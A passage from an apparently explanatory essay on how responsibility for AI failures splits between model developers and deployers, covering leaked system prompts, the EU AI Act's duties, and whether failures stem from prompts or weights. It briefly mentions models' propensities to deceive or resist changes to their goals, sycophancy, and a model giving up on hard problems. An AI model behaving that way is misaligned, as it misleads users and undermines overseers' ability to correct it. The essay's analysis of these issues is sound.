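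Leaks are poor data for finer questions. Most of the files can't be checked for completeness, and 341 of the 407 have no near-copy in another collection that might confirm them. The leaked Claude prompts changed more than ten times as much from one version to the next as the official ones, which Patsakis and colleagues take as a sign of unreliable records. Anthropic and OpenAI account for over half the files, so the totals are less informative about the other 60 companies. The sorting program also classified only 35 of 48 sample paragraphs correctly, as judged by another automated procedure.

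### Where European rules draw the line

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task and go into many products, but it becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The Act's rules for models apply to the companies that develop them. Systems face rules that depend on their use, with stricter ones for uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as judging a person's creditworthiness.

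Suppose a bank licenses a model, writes a system prompt for it, and uses the result under its own name to assess loan applicants. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model, and tell the bank enough to understand what the model can and can't do. If the model is among the most powerful, the developer must also evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

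Because the bank built the system, it has to manage the system's risks, test it, and design it so that people can oversee it. Because the bank also uses the system, it has to assign competent staff to oversee it, monitor the results, and tell applicants that it is using AI in decisions about them. If the bank had bought a finished tool from a software firm, the firm would have the builder's duties and the bank would have only the user's. The rules on models already apply, while those on high-risk systems take effect later.

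Suppose the bank's prompt asks for quick, decisive answers, and the system starts rejecting applicants with foreign-sounding names. The bank should have tested for this, and has to act once it detects the problem through monitoring. The developer may also be at fault if it had seen the tendency in its own tests and didn't tell the bank. A regulator could reach both conclusions without deciding whether the prompt caused the discrimination or triggered a tendency already in the model, because the Act assigns duties in advance, mostly according to what each company builds and controls.

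The legal line also differs from the one between prompt and weights. If the bank used context distillation to move its prompt into the weights, it would change the model but would not normally take on a developer's duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that whoever modifies a model takes on those duties when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and distilling a prompt takes a tiny fraction of that.

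The EU's Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to the rules for model developers, bears more directly on the dispute about dispositions. Its safety chapter, which is for developers of the most powerful models, lists a model's propensities, such as tendencies to deceive or to resist changes to its goals, as one source of risk. It also lists the model's capabilities, its affordances, such as access to tools, and features of its context, such as human oversight. Developers who sign the code also agree to consider the systems that others may build the model into. The code therefore treats dispositions as testable, but does not treat tests of the model alone as sufficient.

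### Three ways to regard the line

Some critics would call the choice between model and product incoherent. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) could support this view, though it is about bias rather than the causes of failures. It describes the position from which a model seems to speak as a series of layers: the training text, the tuning, the system prompt, the application and the conversation. Each layer inherits something from the one before it.

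The best argument that the line between model and product is incoherent is that nobody can observe a model without a setting. Testing the weights requires some input, and even an empty system prompt is a choice. Before Wu and colleagues trained their ten models, changing the system prompt changed which belief six of them chose most often, so those six had no favourite belief independent of the prompt. Context distillation supports the same argument, because a developer can use it to move an instruction from the prompt into the weights while users see almost no difference.

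A model has no neutral, "true" behaviour underneath its settings, but the line between model and product can still be meaningful. Testers can measure a disposition over a range of settings without finding a neutral one. Where an instruction is stored also matters, even if the behaviour is the same, because an instruction trained into the model is much harder to remove than one written in the prompt.

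Others accept the line as a way to divide work between companies, but not as an explanation of what causes failures. The best argument for this view is that companies can divide tasks by what each can see and change, even when the model and its deployment settings interact in ways that make it impossible to divide the blame. The bank can quickly rewrite its prompt and see what happens to its applicants, but only the developer can examine the training. OpenAI sensibly used a system prompt to contain flattery even though the flattery came from training.

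This position is weakest when a failure comes from a combination that neither company tested. The developer can't foresee every prompt, and the bank can't repeat the developer's work, so each may do its own job well and still miss the problem. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the company that builds a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs. Such an agreement helps only if the developer has run tests that resemble the bank's use.

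A narrower position holds that the line between model and product identifies the cause of a failure only when the setting supplied the failure's content. Grok kept bringing up South Africa because someone had instructed it to address that subject. An obedient model instructed to address a different subject would have brought up that one instead. The best argument for blaming the configuration here is that a reader could have predicted the failure from the instruction, knowing only that the model follows instructions. A reader might have predicted rudeness from the instructions xAI blamed in July, but could not have predicted praise for Hitler.

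Many cases fall between these two. A prompt that says a model is incapable supplies that belief, and a reader might guess that the model will become timid. The reader would be less likely to guess that Qwen3-8B will become much more willing to give up on hard problems but hardly more likely to answer "I don't know". The prompt accounts for the part of the result that a reader could have predicted from it, and the weights must account for the rest.

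This position is compatible with context distillation, because a sentence that supplied the content of a failure is still the source of that failure after a developer has trained the sentence into the weights. But its defenders are then separating what someone deliberately told the model to do from what it picked up in training without anyone intending it, which is different from separating the model from the product, since both kinds of influence can be stored in either place.
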